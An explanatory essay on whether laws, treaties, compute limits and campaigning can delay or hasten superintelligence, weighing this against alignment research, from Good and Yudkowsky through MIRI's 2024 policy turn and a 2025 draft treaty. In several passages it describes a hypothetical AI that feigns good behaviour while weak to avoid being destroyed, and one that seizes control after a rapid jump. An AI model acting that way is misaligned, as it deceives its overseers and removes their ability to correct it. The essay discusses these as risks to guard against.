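# Whether Politics Can Speed Up or Delay Superintelligence, and What Campaigning Costs Alignment Research

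## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Since about 2000, people who expect someone to build one have disagreed about how to prepare for it. Some work on the technical problem of making it safe. Others use laws, treaties, lobbying and public pressure to try to change when it arrives, either to delay it or to speed it up. Campaigning takes researchers' time away from technical work, and may also help or hurt that work in less direct ways. So anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, including donors and officials, needs a view on whether politics can change the date at all and how the attempt would affect safety research.

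### Superintelligence and the singularity

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A program that only plays chess does not meet this definition, however well it plays. Neither do companies or the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would consist of and whether it would be conscious.

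The standard argument for expecting machines to go past the human level, instead of stopping near it, comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who made it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument in *Technological Singularity* and called the event the singularity, a point past which existing models of human affairs stop working. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the technical work on AI safety is an attempt to meet something like this condition.

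The speed of the explosion also matters for politics, since a slow one would leave time to legislate while it was under way. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy ones come first, so returns may diminish. Yudkowsky and colleagues guessed that the process would be fast, partly because a stock of cheap hardware might already be available by the time somebody wrote the right software. If they were right, an AI with human-level research ability could reach superintelligence before researchers or policymakers had adequate safety measures ready.

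### Friendly AI, alignment and capabilities

These writers worried that a very capable system might be indifferent to people. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that humans need scarce resources, such as energy, to survive, and that a system with any of a wide range of non-malicious goals might have other uses for them. They added that an unsafe system might behave well while it was still weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it.

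In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He used the term Friendly AI for a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) requires that such an AI stay safe as it improves. Designers therefore may not rely on it having limited intelligence or believing something false, because those safeguards work only for a while.

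Most people now call this work alignment research, meaning technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. The newer term is broader and covers present-day chatbots as well as hypothetical superintelligences. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not they are safer. In practice the two overlap, since a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research and also gives a company a better product. The same firms also employ both kinds of researcher. The essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* mocks this arrangement by imagining Exxon as "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace as "fossil fuel safety", with everyone going to the same parties. It points out that two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies at the time.

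Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to make them, and most proposals to slow AI are aimed at those companies. Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well on its data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their actual speed and by how long they run. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of that peak. Regulators like this measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can predict exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

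A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI, here superintelligence, will arrive. Early timelines relied heavily on hardware. Bostrom estimated the processing power of the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second; the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed more time for the software and for researchers to get access to such machines, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the main obstacle was software, which would require new insight, and they declined to name a date. This disagreement matters politically because a government that controls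 chips has more influence over the timeline if progress is limited by hardware than if it is limited by ideas.

### Two dates

Most of the dispute rests on a simple picture with two dates. The build date is when somebody can first build a superintelligence, and the safety date is when people know how to make one safe. Things can go well if the safety date comes first. Otherwise, somebody may build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe.

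In *AI timelines and strategies*, the mathematician Sarah Constantin (2015) showed how much the value of AI safety research depends on how far away strong AI is. Suppose a basic research programme takes 10 to 20 years. If strong AI is 10 years away, the programme is close to pointless. If it is around 50 years away, the programme is a good idea, and if it is more than 100 years away, the programme can wait.

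Politics acts mainly on the build date and research mainly on the safety date. In this picture the two are interchangeable. Suppose safety knowledge would otherwise arrive three years too late. A law that delays the build date by five years would close the gap, and so would research that brings the safety date forward by five years. If safety knowledge would arrive twenty years too late, neither five-year change would be enough by itself, and if it would arrive early, neither would be necessary. The choice between politics and research therefore depends on which date a given group of people can move further with the money they have. The general form of this idea is Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so as to change the order in which they arrive.

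Each activity also moves the other date, which makes the question harder. A government can fund alignment research and bring the safety date closer. Alignment research can make AI products more useful, attract investment and bring the build date closer. Delaying the build date may also push back the safety date, since much alignment research consists of studying the most capable models available and has to wait for them to exist. Suppose each year of delay sets safety knowledge back by some fraction *k* of a year. Then a delay of *d* years gains only (1 − *k*)*d* years of useful time. The whole delay is useful if *k* is zero, and none of it is if *k* is one. Many arguments over pausing AI are about the size of *k*, though few people put it that way.

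Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that delay could make matters worse. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI of some kind, but it does not obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one, because that is a problem of understanding. He pictured the intelligence a team needs to create AI as a line that sinks as computers improve, with the best existing projects as peaks below it. AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. If that peak is held back while the line keeps sinking, AI comes within reach of less able teams, then of any good programmer, and in the extreme case could arise by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after AI of any kind becomes feasible. Unused computing power that builds up during a delay is now called overhang. The argument assumes that hardware will improve whatever politicians do, which proposals to control chips try to prove wrong.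 Yudkowsky did believe it would, and said he would want to see a worldwide retreat from nuclear weapons before he believed in a worldwide retreat from computing.

An employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts from the same two dates and supports "capability restraint", arguing that safety progress takes time and developers may not otherwise have enough of it. He also expects AI systems to do part of the alignment research. If they can, more capable AI also brings the safety date nearer, and *k* is larger than it would otherwise be.

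### Where the picture is too simple

Safety is a matter of degree. The risk of catastrophe probably falls as knowledge accumulates, perhaps quickly at first and then slowly, so there is no single day on which people know enough. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much the risk falls with each extra year and what is lost by waiting. Yudkowsky gave an example of how people get this wrong. Faced with a certain 20 per cent risk of extinction, they may prefer a plan with an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of ending in a 90 per cent risk, even though its overall risk is about 86 per cent. He was thinking of people who wanted to stop AI altogether, but with different figures the same calculation could favour stopping.

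*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this contest as recurring at every stage of development. Before building each new generation of systems, developers need enough time to make sure that doing so will not be catastrophic. Each stage therefore has its own build date and safety date, and a short delay at one stage might help more than a long delay at another.

Both dates are uncertain, and it may be hard to tell whether the safety date has passed. If an unsafe system can behave well while it is weak, its makers could believe they have solved the problem when they have not.

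It also matters who builds superintelligence, because knowledge of how to make AI safe helps only if the leading developers learn it and use it. Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness from that needed to apply one, or just to accept that one is necessary. He thought that if computing power were so plentiful that safety became a project's main burden, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred, because a single project that skipped the safety work would finish first. Constantin recommended influencing the people who make most of the advances if they are few, and writing engineering standards that everyone can follow if progress is spread over many institutions. A law may change who builds AI as well as when. Yudkowsky expected a ban to hand the lead to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about safety, in which case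 a later build date might be more dangerous.

### How politics could move the build date

Governments have several ways to bring the build date forward.

- Subsidies pay part of the cost of chips, data centres, electricity or research, so that companies build sooner than their own investors would allow.
- Military programmes add a customer with a large budget and a strong reason to stay ahead of foreign rivals.
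- Deregulation removes rules that cost developers time or money, such as permits for power plants or tests before release.

They have rather more ways to push it back.

- Compute limits forbid training runs above a set number of operations.
- Licensing obliges a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a powerful model.
- Liability law makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which makes haste more expensive.
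- Chip controls restrict who can buy or export the specialised processors that training requires.
- Treaties bind several states to restrictions of this kind at once, so that none of them loses ground by holding back alone.

A restriction can be a pause, which ends on a set date or when a condition is met, or a ban, which lasts until someone lifts it. In the comments on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the corresponding camps are "don't until safely" and "don't ever". One commenter sees little reason for the two camps to quarrel now, because governments can lift bans too.

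People have disputed from the start whether any of this would work. Vinge held that progress would continue even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the milder claim that these advantages would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. Some people go further and recommend racing. *Against racing to AGI* describes and rejects the view that powerful nations serve their own interest by accelerating toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) before their competitors do. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, makes safety research less likely to succeed and may not bring the winner lasting dominance, and that international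 cooperation remains possible. As early as 2012, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on the web forum LessWrong, listed among its open problems how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly, and whether any publicity could be bad for the cause.

There are four main positions on the two dates. People who put research first think that politics can do little good by trying to change the build date, and that effort helps most when it goes toward the safety date. Supporters of a public campaign to stop expect research to finish too late, and want voters and legislators to halt development. Advocates of pacing from within work inside companies and governments for slower progress under certain conditions. Supporters of speed want to hasten AI or leave its pace alone, because they value the benefits, fear a rival's lead or doubt the danger. The four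 groups disagree on five questions. Can politics change the build date? Would anyone make good use of the time gained? Do warnings about superintelligence speed up its development? Does campaigning win or lose allies for safety? How should people who care about the outcome divide their money and staff between research and campaigning?

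## The case for putting research first

For most of its first two decades, MIRI acted on the view that people who fear superintelligence should put their effort into making it safe, because attempts to ban or regulate it would fail or do harm. Yudkowsky first argued this at length in the last pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, when the institute was about a year old.

### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

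Yudkowsky gave a minus sign to regulation and to relinquishment, the attempt to prevent anyone from ever developing a technology. He gave a plus sign to selective support, which means picking a technology one likes and helping it along.

Yudkowsky's case against regulation starts from his expectation that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that those researchers would be the people most likely to get Friendly AI right. A committee, or Congress, he thought, would enforce whatever its members found plausible. In 2001 that meant something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, permanent commands that hold back a machine's supposed desire to dominate. In his view an AI that needs holding back is already a failure, so such rules would push developers toward the wrong design. He granted that a review board would help if at least one leading project understood less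 than the board did, but it would also impose its ideas on every project that understood more.

Yudkowsky also doubted that inspectors could check compliance. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their own blueprints, so that any copying error turns the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can look for that encryption, but would find it much harder to tell whether a team of programmers has been honest with itself about what it is teaching an AI. He compared a rule requiring such honesty to a law requiring modular code (code split into self-contained parts). Programmers who don't grasp the idea would write code that only looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI, and he preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's work.

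Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for relinquishment in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Yudkowsky answered that a campaign against AI has to stop every government, faction and lone programmer, whereas a campaign against cloning can succeed by keeping cloning rare. He expected public hostility to slow both AI and safety research while computers kept improving. He also thought a ban would drive projects out of public view and stop academics from spreading ideas about safety. He conceded that campaigners who described the risks accurately would do less damage, but thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would exist.

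Selective support doesn't require a minimum level of political power. Each person who joins or funds a research project helps a little straight away, while a ban achieves nothing until its supporters can pass it.

### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) generalized this last point in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, classifying plans by how many people have to cooperate for them to work.

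- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature or an electorate, but survives some refusals.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task.

Speeding up a good technology is local, slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian, and stopping one altogether tends to be unanimous.

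Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies could work, but that they take decades and some luck. People overestimate the odds because history books cover the movements that had an effect and leave out the far larger number that had none. He told readers not to attempt such a strategy unless they would give their whole lives to it. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for research was hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

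The right strategy for AI depends on what one badly built AI could do. If AIs improve slowly and a majority of safe ones could contain a few dangerous ones, then most builders have to be careful, but not all of them. Legislation can help, for instance by requiring researchers to publish their safety plans or penalising those whose systems cause damage. If an AI can instead jump quickly to superintelligence and take control before anyone responds, the outcome depends on the first one that does. Its builders have to get it right at the first attempt, which is extremely difficult, but in principle a single team could do it.

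Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in AI progress were more likely than not, and that it was safer to prepare for them. Technical work meant for a fast jump would still be useful if progress was slow, whereas a plan that relies on most builders being careful fails completely if the first AI decides the outcome.

### McGinnis's legal version

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, reached a similar conclusion from international relations. A law professor at Northwestern University, he argued that states would not give AI up because they gain military advantage from computing. He thought a treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because a bomb requires large facilities while AI research "can be done in a garage". Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous AI work, but McGinnis expected many to refuse because they would not share Joy's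 forecast. He also expected governments to overrule the oath for the sake of defence, and industry to pay people to ignore it. Even scientists who meant to keep it, he argued, could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to strong AI.

He read the Singularity Institute as wanting government not to intervene, but he wanted the United States to pay for Friendly AI research. He thought a prize would probably not work, because officials could not define what would win it. Instead he proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

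These grants would bring forward both the safety date and the build date. McGinnis wanted both to come sooner because he expected AI to help governments assess other new technologies, and hoped that a Friendly system with a head start could help protect people from less friendly ones. He was willing to bring the build date forward because he thought the danger was manageable: an AI might be indifferent to people, but programmers could make it weigh human values in its decisions. Yudkowsky thought getting an AI to do that was the hard part.

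### The argument in steps

Together these writings give four reasons to put research first.

1. Bans leak. Careful builders obey them, and the lead passes to people who care less about safety.
2. Politics is too slow to finish in time and too blunt to require the right thing.
3. Delay leaves the danger in place. Only a working method for building a safe superintelligence ends it.
4. A few able researchers could find such a method, and each of them counts for more in a small field than in a mass movement.

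### Would a ban leak?

Contributors to LessWrong argued about this between 2010 and 2013. In about 2012 one of them asked why nobody simply tried to prevent AGI for the foreseeable future. The contributor thought that surveillance, limits on information and global coordination might all make AI less dangerous when it came, and that ten thousand years of such work would be well worth the wait if it cut the risk by even 1 per cent.

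The replies pointed to the history of cryptography. In the 1970s and early 1980s the US National Security Agency controlled research on codes by denying funding, classifying results and restricting exports. Then an international research community grew up, some of the work moved to Europe and Asia, and in the 1990s the agency gave up on controlling software as well. The case is a good example of work leaking past controls, but it also shows that controls can bind a large company, since the export rules kept Microsoft from building cryptography into Windows for more than a decade. Foreign companies supplied products instead, so the rules delayed Microsoft more than they delayed the technology. How much time a similar rule would gain for AI safety depends on how far the firms it doesn't cover are behind the firms it does.

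McGinnis's garage example is weaker now that frontier models are trained in large data centres, which a government can find more easily. But training gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve, so a limit that binds only large companies today would later let smaller ones train comparable models. His point about rival states remains stronger because it never depended on garages.

The cost of training also bears on the 2008 classification. Stopping AI requires unanimity only if any small group can build it. If the work needs a few very large companies and a few chipmakers, then stopping it for a while requires the cooperation of the governments that control them. That is still very difficult, but much closer to a majoritarian task. Yudkowsky treated what one defector could do as a fact that people could not change. That may be true of a finished superintelligence, but laws and export rules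 can affect who gets the means to build one.

### Slow and blunt politics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in 2003 that the institute failed to recognise the importance of politics in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky quoted this criticism on a mailing list and challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would make a good outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He wrote that no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard (2003) replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate.

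That reply is a reason to want a good rule, but it doesn't show that governments would adopt one. Yudkowsky's challenge is now partly met, because a limit on training compute is a specific rule, but people still dispute whether such a limit would make anyone safer.

Other LessWrong contributors thought political work premature. One guessed that politics would change so much before advanced AI arrived that the present US government was as relevant to it as ancient Rome was to nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to wait if advanced AI is centuries away, but a poor one if it is twenty years away. Another argument from the period was that the right moment for a ban would never come. Before a dramatic demonstration of AGI, people would be enjoying the benefits of ordinary AI, and officials would be unable to tell the two apart. Afterwards, every state would see how valuable AGI was. The contributor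 who wanted prevention accepted that governments would struggle to single out AGI, and proposed an extremely blunt alternative, which was to slow whole industries or perhaps economic growth itself.

The 2008 chapter's point about speed may have supported the opposite advice, because if a political movement needs decades, people who expect to need one should start early. A movement that began when the chapter appeared would have had eighteen years by 2026.

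### Research that comes too late

A ban has to hold for as long as anyone could build the technology, whereas a method for building it safely may have to work only once. Delay could also lose lives. According to one reply to the prevention proposal, roughly two people die every second, or about six billion in a century, and a friendly superintelligence might have saved some of them. Someone who counts all future generations equally could still accept that loss for a small cut in the risk of extinction, as the proposer did.

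This is a reason to do the research, but it does not show that the research will be finished before the build date. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told Yudkowsky that completing the theory before starting to build was a risky plan. In the 2012 discussion of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a participant from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, said his main disagreement with the Singularity Institute was that he thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time. Another participant asked who at the Singularity Institute thought otherwise.

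The man from Oxford did not turn to prevention either, because he thought attempts to stop dangerous AI were unlikely to succeed. He recommended helping companies make their systems safer, since nagging them would not be enough. A critic replied that it might be right to push companies not to build AGI at all. Guidelines for a supposedly safe design could make that harder to argue, because builders would think somebody had dealt with the problem.

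Yudkowsky's estimate of how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have risen. In 2001 he expected even a hurried project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) transcribes a discussion from October 2013 in which he and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, explained their strategy to three sceptical visitors. Yudkowsky said that a project would need to work with great concern for safety from the ground up, and that he had never had much hope of handing results to some random project about to destroy the world. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower methods, which is very different from what a team would design with safety in mind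 from the start.

Companies have since taken something close to the route Muehlhauser described. The research MIRI preferred would therefore have helped only if somebody had persuaded builders to choose a slower and more difficult design. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the visitors, raised this problem at the time. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later developers could add it to a system. Building it in from the beginning would need the least technical work but much more outreach. Dario Amodei, another visitor and later a co-founder of Anthropic, doubted that opaque components such as a vision system would necessarily make the whole AI dangerous. If he was right, researchers could do useful safety work on the systems companies were going to build anyway.

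### A few researchers or a movement

Yudkowsky urged the mathematician John Baez to leave environmental work, arguing that millions of bright people were already doing it. *What To Do*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, took up Baez's decision to stay with his own environmental project because it was at least trying something new.

An able person might choose a small field because one more person can make a larger difference there. If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, one more person adds about ten thousand times as much to a field of a hundred as to a field of a million, provided the two problems are equally important and equally tractable. The comparison depends heavily on that proviso. The LessWrong member who started the discussion suspected Baez of rationalising, but another commenter pointed out that Baez might just have put different probabilities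 on the risks.

The same reasoning applies to campaigning. In 2011 hardly anyone was campaigning about superintelligence, so the first few campaigners would also have found little already done. To prefer research, one must also assume that a lone campaigner achieves almost nothing until many others join, while a lone researcher might solve a problem. The claim about campaigners is plausible for mass protest, but much less plausible for drafting a bill or advising a minister, which a few people can do.

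Muehlhauser gave other reasons in 2013. He argued that technical problems attracted very able people more easily than strategy did, and he hoped those people would then think about strategy as well. He also said that academics took technical work more seriously, and he expected people to discover some strategic facts only when they tried to design a safe AI. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting, had the best mix of skills.

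A small group also has little say over who builds the first AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argued that a government had a decent chance of building it, because powerful militaries would not leave such research in private hands indefinitely. It also argued that an arms race could lead governments to take more risks. If a government did build it, researchers would need officials to adopt their methods, and relations between states would affect whether officials had time to listen.

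### Research first in 2025 and 2026

MIRI stopped putting research first in 2024, when it turned mainly to public campaigning. Those who still put research first include members of the AI companies' safety teams and of small non-profits such as Redwood Research, which designs safeguards meant to work even if a model is acting against its makers. A handful of employees could install some of these safeguards even at a company in a hurry, whether or not the law requires them.

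Researchers today can also experiment on capable models, which did not exist in 2001 or 2013, and many expect AI systems to take over part of the work. Research therefore looks more promising than it did when MIRI was trying to solve the problem on paper. This does not imply that regulation does harm, and the Anthropic employee who expects this help from AI also favours slowing AI development. Governments have begun to fund alignment research, as McGinnis wanted. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for it.

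## The case for a public campaign to stop

People who want governments to stop superintelligence agree with much of the case for alignment research. They accept that the danger is real and that making a superintelligence safe is very hard. Because it is so hard, they expect the research to finish too late, so they want superintelligence delayed.

Bill Joy made an early version of this case in his 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves, so that a single accident or malicious person could do enormous harm. He doubted that defences would keep up, so he wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, with inspections like those for biological weapons. Few people who worried about superintelligence took up the idea over the next twenty years.

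### Grace's complaint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, asked her colleagues why they should not try to slow AI down. She thought they were applying a double standard. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, and had treated the difficulty as a reason to try harder. When that went badly and someone suggested preventing the dangerous machines instead, they called it hopeless because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace argued that nobody had shown slowing AI to be much harder than building a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one, though she did not say it would be easy and was only tentatively in favour of trying.

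She had fairly ordinary measures in mind, though she suspected that her colleagues heard "slow down AI" and pictured either terrorism or a world government. Companies could agree in advance on the situations in which they would pause. Governments could restrict the supply of chips, journals could hold back dangerous results, and researchers who thought their own work might kill everyone could organise and refuse to do it.

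Grace rejected the claim, made in some of the objections she had collected, that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She replied that people do so all the time, and her examples included human cloning, nuclear energy and many kinds of medical research. She also thought her colleagues tended to treat any pressure as infinitely strong and any obstacle short of a total ban as worthless. A rule that stops four dangerous projects out of five, or stops all of them for three years, still has some value.

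Another objection is that regulators don't understand advanced AI and would write bad rules. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no legislature could write a rule that would guarantee a Friendly AI. Grace answered that slowing a broad field takes far less understanding than steering it, and that ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to. This is a good answer if the aim is delay, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other worry, that a clumsy rule might slow the careful developers most.

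Her colleagues also doubted that they could persuade enough people. Grace pointed out that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. She had never had trouble discussing the subject with strangers, including taxi drivers and her therapist. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Her conversations are weak evidence of whether voters would give up a product or a job for safety, because the people she talked to gave up nothing by agreeing with her.

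Many people in AI safety are friends with people who build AI, and some described campaigning for slower progress as "defecting" against them. Grace thought the word was unfair, since the builders do not want to destroy the world either and have no right to put it at risk. If safety researchers feared that companies would retaliate, she wrote, they should say that instead. Anyone who thought safety researchers would lose too much by campaigning could still hope that other people would do it.

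Yudkowsky feared that even a huge effort to slow AI would gain only a year or two. Grace thought that could still be worthwhile, because research would continue, relations between states might improve, and public opinion might shift enough to allow a longer delay. She also doubted the delay would be so short, since regulation and public distaste often cause much longer delays. She did not settle whether a slowdown now would lead to a faster and more dangerous burst of progress later.

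### Is it a race?

Grace gave the most space to the objection that a country which slows down will lose an arms race. She answered it with simple games in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then added a chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, in which case each player loses ten units. The table shows one player's expected result.

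| Chance that building destroys everything | Nobody builds | Only you build | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building carries no risk of destruction, you should build no matter what the other player does, which is the usual picture of an arms race. If destruction is certain, you should never build. If the risk is 50 per cent, you should build only if the other player will.

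Grace stressed that her payoffs were invented, but simple algebra shows which of them affect the decision to build. With her numbers, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent. If destruction is a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, which is surely closer to how most people feel about extinction, that threshold drops to about 8 per cent. But a player who is sure the other will build should build too at any risk below 90 per cent, however terrible destruction would be, because the risk exists either way.

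In this game, each side will stop only if it is convinced of the danger and believes that the other is holding back. The second condition is why campaigners who have thought about treaties spend so much effort on inspection. The players may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 2 per cent and the other at 40, the first will build, which gives the second a reason to build too.

In a more elaborate model, Grace let each player divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the opponent puts no effort into safety and has somewhat worse plans for the future, while an unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. If half of your safety work also protects the opponent's AI, your best choice is still to put all your effort into safety and let the other side win. This is a good argument against racing, but not specifically for a ban, since someone who puts research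 first could use it too. The argument also depends on the other side using your safety research.

### Why MIRI changed its mind

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would now come before research. Its top priority became raising the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. It would still do some research, partly to support that aim.

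MIRI gave two main reasons. The first was that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By the end of 2020, the institute's leaders had concluded that the new research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. They thought the rest of the field was mostly working on things that avoided the central difficulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were also more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

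The second reason was that the public and politicians had been more open to the subject than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week his article was the most-read page on the magazine's site. That spring the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When MIRI's chief executive attended a US Senate forum later that year, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

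MIRI thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to prevent disaster, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. That comparison depends heavily on the first reason. Someone who expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, or who has more faith in the companies' methods, could accept all of MIRI's observations about public opinion and still choose research. A MIRI staff member dissented from the new strategy on roughly these grounds, arguing that the institute was better at research and should direct its research at safety standards and the officials who would write them. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

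The second reason was that a campaign could get politicians' attention. Attention is much easier to get than legislation, and a politician who asks about doom in a meeting will not necessarily vote for a law.

### What campaigners ask for

Campaigners' demands have grown since 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the companies did not pause. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little.

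In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 letter, which specified a level of capability and a length of time, the statement sets a goal and leaves the means to governments, which probably made it easier for such a varied group to sign.

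In 2026 protesters under the name Stop the AI Race marched to AI companies' offices in San Francisco. They asked the head of each company to publicly promise to pause if the other leading developers did the same. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that there were also bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain.

MIRI also has a fallback for governments that are not ready to stop. It wants them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. This would commit them to much less than a ban, so officials who are unsure about the risk could support it. But governments would still have to decide to use the switch in time.

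### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's governance researchers published in November 2025. It contains the full text of an example agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and people could keep using today's AI systems.

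Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The 100-day run on ten thousand chips described earlier would use 35 times the upper limit.

To check compliance, governments would locate the specialised chips. Owners of anything larger than a small cluster, roughly 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, would have to keep their chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen such chips, each running at an actual speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A few hidden clusters of this size would therefore pose little threat by themselves, but somebody who found a good way to link hundreds of them could do a forbidden run in days or weeks.

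This is partly why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Members would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as better methods for training across scattered chips. Ordinary improvements in training methods would also weaken the limits. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and anyone could train it legally.

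The curbs on research are probably the hardest part to enforce. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, whereas a new training method may be a few pages of mathematics. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and they would miss some violations. The drafters do not think governments are ready to sign such an agreement, so they also describe how states could approach it in stages.

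### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September.

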